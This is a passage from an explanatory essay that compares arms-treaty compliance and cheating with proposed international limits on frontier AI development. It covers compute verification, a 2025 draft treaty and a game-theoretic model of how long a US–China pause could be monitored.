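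The improvements soon exposed a second cheat. North Korea had joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its nuclear material until 1992. It told them it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Within months, their samples showed that it had separated plutonium at least three times. In February 1993 the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, and the following month North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

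The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended its withdrawal with one day left. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors less suitable for making bombs. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, saying it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993.

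The UN Security Council did not punish North Korea for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it imposed broad sanctions only after the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006. Inspectors had done their job quickly in 1992, but other governments were unwilling to go to war over what they found and had no lesser measure that could make North Korea stop.

South Korea and Japan had the most to fear from a North Korean bomb, but both stayed in the treaty and did not build their own. Both rely on an American promise to defend them. No other member has left since North Korea, though Iran might. In October, Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described Iran as at a crossroads, with the United States still waging war on it. Members of Iran's parliament debated leaving in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine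 and exit from NPT* (2026).

### What a good compliance record proves

Spectacular breaches are unusual, and most states keep most of their treaties. In the early 1990s, a group of scholars, whom Downs and colleagues call the "managerial" school, concluded from this that there is little need to punish breaches. Its leading members, the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, wrote that a breach is "not necessarily, perhaps not even usually, the result of deliberate defiance". They blamed unclear wording, governments that lacked the means to comply, and social or economic changes outside anyone's control. They proposed better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness. They also warned that retaliation can set off a long cycle of reprisals, which may do more damage than a minor breach.

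Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but doubt that it means much. They compare treaties to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes despite losing most of its rehearsals, which may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules that they expect members to break. Interpreting a compliance rate therefore requires knowing how "deep" the treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

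In one model of trade agreements, deeper treaties need stronger punishments. Two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 percent can sustain an equal cut of 5 percent if each threatens to answer cheating with two rounds of higher tariffs. Even a threat to punish forever can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as cuts deepen. Similarly, developers would comply with a cap on AI development set just above what they all already planned, but the cap would not slow any of them down.

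The same arms treaty can require little of one member and a lot of another. The Biological Weapons Convention required almost nothing new of the United States, but the Soviet Union would have had to give up weapons it wanted, and the Soviets cheated. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no serious plans for a bomb, but Iraq and North Korea did. Counting the members that complied would therefore overstate how well the treaty restrains a government that wants nuclear weapons.

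The argument is harder to apply to treaties that required large changes and worked. Downs and colleagues concede that the treaties that cut nuclear missiles around the end of the Cold War look deep, even though they had little enforcement. They then question this because the Soviet Union was changing so much that it might have disarmed anyway. They may be right, but nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so a sceptic can nearly always call a successful treaty shallow. The same doubt applies to the destruction of chemical weapons, since the United States had decided to destroy most of its stockpile before the convention existed.

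The managerial school is right about some breaches. The extra 3,000 tons on the American carriers came from a doubtful reading of an unclear clause, and practical problems delayed the destruction of American chemical weapons. Punishment would not have helped much in either case. But unclear wording cannot explain a secret network of germ laboratories or Iraq's hidden magnets, and technical help will not persuade a government to give up weapons it wants to keep.

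Oil tankers complied much better with pollution rules once violations became easier to detect and punish. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. They could rarely catch offenders, and discharges were between three and more than thirty times the legal limit. They then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that crews would no longer need to pump oily water overboard. Inspectors in port could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, and a country could detain a ship that did not. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from easier inspection and how much from the penalty.

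### When a regime survives a defector

Secret cheating did not end any of the four regimes. Only the naval limits collapsed, and that was after a major power had left openly. Even then, three members kept some of the rules until the Second World War. This suggests that one defector does not usually bring down a treaty, but four well-known cases cannot show how often treaties fail. Treaties become famous partly because they last, and these cases leave out negotiations that failed because the parties did not trust each other, as well as breaches that nobody has discovered.

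Which member defected seems to have mattered a great deal. The United States and Britain decided how many battleships they needed largely by comparison with Japan's fleet, so they could not limit their own fleets for long once Japan was free to build. Syria's chemical weapons gave most members no reason to want their own. North Korea's bomb frightened its neighbours, but they had a powerful ally for protection. A regime can probably survive a defector if the other members can stay safe without copying it.

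Treaties also benefit from giving members a response between doing nothing and leaving. The naval escalator clauses, the suspension of Syria's vote and the stronger nuclear inspections all let members react while keeping the rest of the agreement. By contrast, when Russia broke the ban on intermediate-range missiles, the United States found few options other than withdrawal. Responses short of withdrawal do not necessarily change the defector's behaviour. Syria kept its hidden weapons until its government fell, and North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

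The remaining treaty members also had time to respond. North Korea did not test a bomb until more than three years after it left the treaty. The Soviet germ weapons programme went undiscovered for longer, but it did not give Moscow a decisive advantage over countries with nuclear weapons.

An arms treaty can stay in force without preventing what it bans. The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a founding member of the Biological Weapons Convention, and Syrians died in gas attacks after their government had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

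A limit on AI could probably withstand a breach by a developer well behind the leaders, if the others could stay ahead without racing. A departure by the United States or China would be much more like Japan's in 1936. The restraint that helped the other treaties survive would also be harder to maintain, because most governments had little use for anthrax or sarin, while every frontier developer wants a more capable model.

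## Detecting a secret AI advance in time to respond

Members of older arms treaties often had years to respond when another member cheated. Parties to a limit on AI might have only months, so inspectors would need to find a breach while the other parties could still catch up. Inspectors would probably notice a huge new data centre, but they would find it much harder to discover a new training method that a few researchers had tested on a handful of chips.

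### Counting chips and watching data centres

Compute is the easiest part of AI development to inspect. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes it as one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because frontier developers cannot work without it. Few companies can supply it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, though China is building its own supply chain.

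Larger data centres are easier to detect. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure the size of data centres in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. They judge that a site with 100,000 of these chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding a site with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

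Public information about data centres is often incomplete, so the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines satellite pictures as an independent check. These pictures can show that a site is growing, but inspectors need other evidence to learn what its chips are computing. They could measure power, heat and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work and compare the results. With 2025 methods, chips had to exchange much more data to train a model than to run a finished one. Slow cables between chips would therefore make large-scale training impractical while still letting a company serve its customers.

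### The draft treaty of 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent artificial superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. They think this could take decades. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² arithmetic operations | No approval needed |
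| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it after seeing the code and data |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Not allowed, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Owning chips equivalent to 16 H100s or fewer | No registration |
| Owning a larger cluster | The chips must be at a declared site that inspectors monitor |

Governments would have 120 days to find and register the larger clusters. Owners could keep their chips and continue to run existing models under supervision.

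Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that a developer using them efficiently would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one. A small unregistered cluster is therefore a poor way to carry out a forbidden training run, as long as training methods stay the same.

If past trends continue, however, algorithms would improve enough within about a year for a permitted training run to match DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took three times as many operations to train as the treaty allows. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts regularly revise the limit, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of compute. The draft treaty also allows quick revisions, but it restricts the research that makes them necessary.

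Its rules for surprise inspections have a large gap. A country would have to open a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's Executive Council had unanimously approved the inspection. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, who could receive asylum abroad.

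If inspectors found a serious breach, the other members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the chips. Scher and colleagues think this threat would deter cheating. But it is hard to imagine either nuclear power calmly accepting such an attack from the other, even with a clause forbidding retaliation.

The draft mainly controls training because Scher and colleagues thought that running the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research. That assumption is much weaker now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development tasks. Scher and colleagues warned that if models could automate a substantial part of AI research, inspectors would also have to control how people used them, which would be more intrusive.

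### Research that leaves little trace

Some important discoveries need few chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half the number that the draft treaty would let anyone own without registering. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

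Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers on a secret project would eventually want to test their discoveries at scale. Most of the world's large clusters would be under supervision. Inspectors could stop the project from using those clusters by checking the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods, even if they never found the original experiments.

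Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support limits on research. They fall into four groups:

| Target | Examples | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, searches | Inspectors may not know where to look |
| Declared AI organisations and their researchers | Resident auditors, automated code review, monitoring software on work computers | Inspectors may learn trade secrets |
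| Registered chips | Review of training code and data, scanning of models' conversations | Unregistered chips escape the checks |
| The spread of models and methods | Better security, limits on releasing models that can do AI research | Others may already have copies |

Scher estimates that only tens of thousands of people are skilled enough to make a difference, which makes interviews and whistleblowing more practical. He guesses informally that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level.

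These advantages shrink as AI systems take over the research, because a model is easy to copy and much harder to find than a person. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for inspectors, because these centres could run both the experiments and the AI researchers. However, inspectors could monitor registered AI systems more closely than they could acceptably monitor people.

The burden on human researchers could still be severe. Under the draft treaty, governments would have to stop them from publishing, teaching or sharing prohibited work. Officials might also track former AI researchers' jobs and question them about what they were doing. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science.

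Automated code review could protect some privacy by reporting only suspected breaches, but both sides would have to trust the software. The draft exempts research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, but the boundary would often be unclear because a cheaper way to train a medical model might also work for a general one. These drawbacks are a good reason to try a limit on training first, though better algorithms would make that limit less effective every year.

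### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has proposed a long agreement of this kind. Its *AI 2040* presents "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan as a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would build up their systems slowly.

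In the scenario, the two governments reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, they declare their compute, allow training only in clusters that inspectors have audited, and make research transparent. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

In a November 2026 model, the economist Li Gan examines whether a leader and a follower could each respond to cheating in time. The catch-up time is how long the follower, working at full speed, would need to reach the capability at which the leader had stopped. The leader's response window, the time it has to act on a secret advance, is the catch-up time minus any delay in restarting its own programme.

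The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to learn. If the follower's own research proceeds at a steady rate, Gan gives the catch-up time as

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops.

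Suppose the follower is six months behind and gets four-fifths of its speed from diffusion. Then u is 4, δ is about 0.13, and the catch-up time is about 12 months. The follower closes the first half of the gap in less than four months but needs more than eight for the second half. If the same speed came entirely from its own research, it would need only six months in total.

Gan's main calibration, in which research speeds up as models improve, also uses a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both based on the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan inferred from these two figures that diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, but did not measure that share.

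During a joint pause, both countries stop trying to build more capable AI but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute doubles the speed of research. A country that cheats later therefore starts from the same capability but can advance faster. The catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two years, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

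An inspection system that took ten months to discover a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but too slow for a breach that began a year later, because the follower would have passed the leader before inspectors discovered it.

### When monitoring becomes too expensive

Gan's game gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for strategic control, which the two share equally unless one gets away with a secret advance. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The expected payoffs before paying for monitoring are:

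| What a country and its rival do | Risk of catastrophe | Country's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival does not respond in time | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 1.0.

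Inspectors can change that. Let m be the rate at which they would discover a continuing breach, in findings per month, and let w be the response window in months. They catch a cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts and the cheat gets only 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

This is the deterrence condition. With a 12-month window, m has to be at least 0.032.

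Each country gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27m. A country will join the agreement only if monitoring takes away no more than the country gains (the participation condition), so both will accept m only up to 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

The shortest window that satisfies both conditions is 6.89 months. If restarting takes no time, the response window equals the catch-up time, which falls to that level at month 18.9:

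| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would rather race and get 1.0 than pay for the inspections.

The last month in which the agreement can work depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how quickly a country can restart:

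| Monitoring cost | No restart delay | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the assumed cost | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Assumed cost | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the assumed cost | Never | Never | Never |

The game stops applying at month 31.8, but this does not mean that cooperation fails then. The example assumes a 36-month pause and a catch-up time of 4.2 months, so a follower that started cheating after month 31.8 could not pass the leader before the leader restarted on schedule.

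The countries could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check that they do. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk under a joint pause by about a third, from 10 percent to 6.8 percent in the game. Cooperation would then be worth 2.6 instead of 2.5 and would remain possible until month 25.5. The agreement would still last longer than 18.9 months if checking the safety work raised the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

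### What the dates leave out

In this model, monitoring can deter cheating without catching it very often. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that would deter cheating has only a 32 percent chance of discovering a breach in time. The most monitoring that both countries would pay for raises that chance to only 49 percent. To reduce a cheat's chance of success to 10 percent, they would need to spend about three and a half times that maximum.

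That may be enough for a government that accepts the model's payoffs, but not for one that doubts the danger. If a follower believed AI carried no risk of catastrophe, Gan's formulas would give it a payoff of 2.8 from a joint pause, 4.2 from a successful secret advance and 2.2 from a race. It would then accept and keep the agreement only if the response window were at least 54 months.

Gan chose the game's risks for illustration. The wider model also uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if AI develops at full speed over 18 months. That figure is a judgement from the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. Using it, the model gives an 80 percent risk of catastrophe if the two countries race, compared with 2.3 percent if they jointly pause for 36 months.

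When the full-speed risk is 75 percent, the leader's threat to restart is not believable, because the leader would rather keep waiting even after discovering a breach. The threat works only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race safe enough, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. When the risk is 25 percent, the threat works from the beginning, but the agreement is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. The 18.9-month result therefore depends on a level of danger between these two cases.

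Gan also counts a breakout as successful as soon as the follower passes the halted leader. But the follower's own research is only about 13 percent as fast as the leader's at the same capability. In the calibration, a leader that stayed halted for the full 36 months would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. A secret advance is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead for something important, such as disabling the leader's programme.

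The model's monitoring cost covers resources but leaves out the trade-off between transparency and security, which could make the agreement end much sooner. The model also assumes that every reported breach is real, but a false alarm could restart the race.

Rivals that are more alike have less time to detect a secret advance and respond. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. The agreement could not begin at the assumed monitoring cost, though it could at half that cost.

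Plan A's five-year pause is longer than any of these examples allow, but its terms might be better. The response window shrinks mainly because both countries keep adding chips. Scher and colleagues' treaty would let its council limit chip production to prevent such stockpiling. If compute stopped growing entirely, the catch-up time in Gan's model would stop falling. A cap on data centres therefore seems worth adding to a pause in training, although secret improvements in algorithms could still shorten the window.

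### Why copying affects the response window

A follower can learn from a leader through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models.

The United States could safely pause for longer if more of Chinese developers' progress comes from what they learn from American developers. Gan compares followers that are all six months behind and moving at the same speed when the leader stops. A follower that gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader needs 12 months to catch up, and an agreement to pause can last until month 18.9. A follower that gets 41 percent that way needs 7.6 months, and the agreement can last only until month 2.5.

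If Chinese developers depend mainly on learning from American models, their progress would slow considerably once those models stopped improving, but the United States would have less time to respond if they depend more on their own research. An accusation of distillation does not show how much of a developer's progress came from copying. Diffusion in the model also includes ways of learning from the leader other than distillation.

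Reducing copying would give the leader more time, unless the follower could make up for it with more research. In Gan's calibration, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Plan A's research transparency would make secret work harder to hide, but it might also shorten that time by revealing the leader's methods to the follower.

### How a planned ending changes the incentive to cheat

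An agreement also needs rules for when its limits end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed older treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specified exactly what would show that its purpose had been achieved. They mostly set rules for members that wanted to leave early. Finke compares several conditions for relaxing a limit on AI:

| Condition | Advantage | Problem |
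|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Everyone can tell when it happens | AI may still be dangerous |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Fairly easy to check | The safety of limited models says little about stronger ones |
| Experts agree that the world is prepared | Closest to the agreement's purpose | Governments may reject the experts' judgement |
| Countries create a joint AI project | Fewer competitors | An essential member could refuse to join |
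| A new organisation sets the conditions later | It can learn from the pause first | Governments sign without knowing the conditions |

How long restrictions should last depends on their objective. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence for as long as it is unsafe, so their treaty has no end date. Plan A is meant to delay superintelligence while safety research catches up, and it has a scheduled restart. Finke wants governments to limit training compute for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two more years or end it.

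An agreement with a fixed end date gives developers a reason to prepare for a race. Finke warns that if they expect it to lapse, they can spend its last years getting ready to expand as soon as it does. They might stockpile chips or plan large training runs without breaking the limit, so the parties might need to restrict these preparations too.

However, a fixed end date for a pause removes one reason to cheat near the end. In Gan's example, a follower that begins a secret advance after month 31.8 cannot pass the leader before the scheduled restart. This protection disappears if both sides expect to renew the pause, because the follower then has more time to catch up and may also have much more compute by the renewal date.

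Members also need a way to leave if an outsider starts to catch up. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long. Scher and colleagues would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and to remove its large clusters or make them unusable. This would prevent a quick return to racing, but a country leaving because it felt threatened would be especially unwilling to give up its chips.

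If other members needed only one or two months to restart, four months' notice would give them enough time, and a country that left openly would gain little head start. To gain a larger one, a country could prepare in secret before giving notice, much as the Soviet Union prepared its 1961 nuclear tests while the moratorium was still in force.
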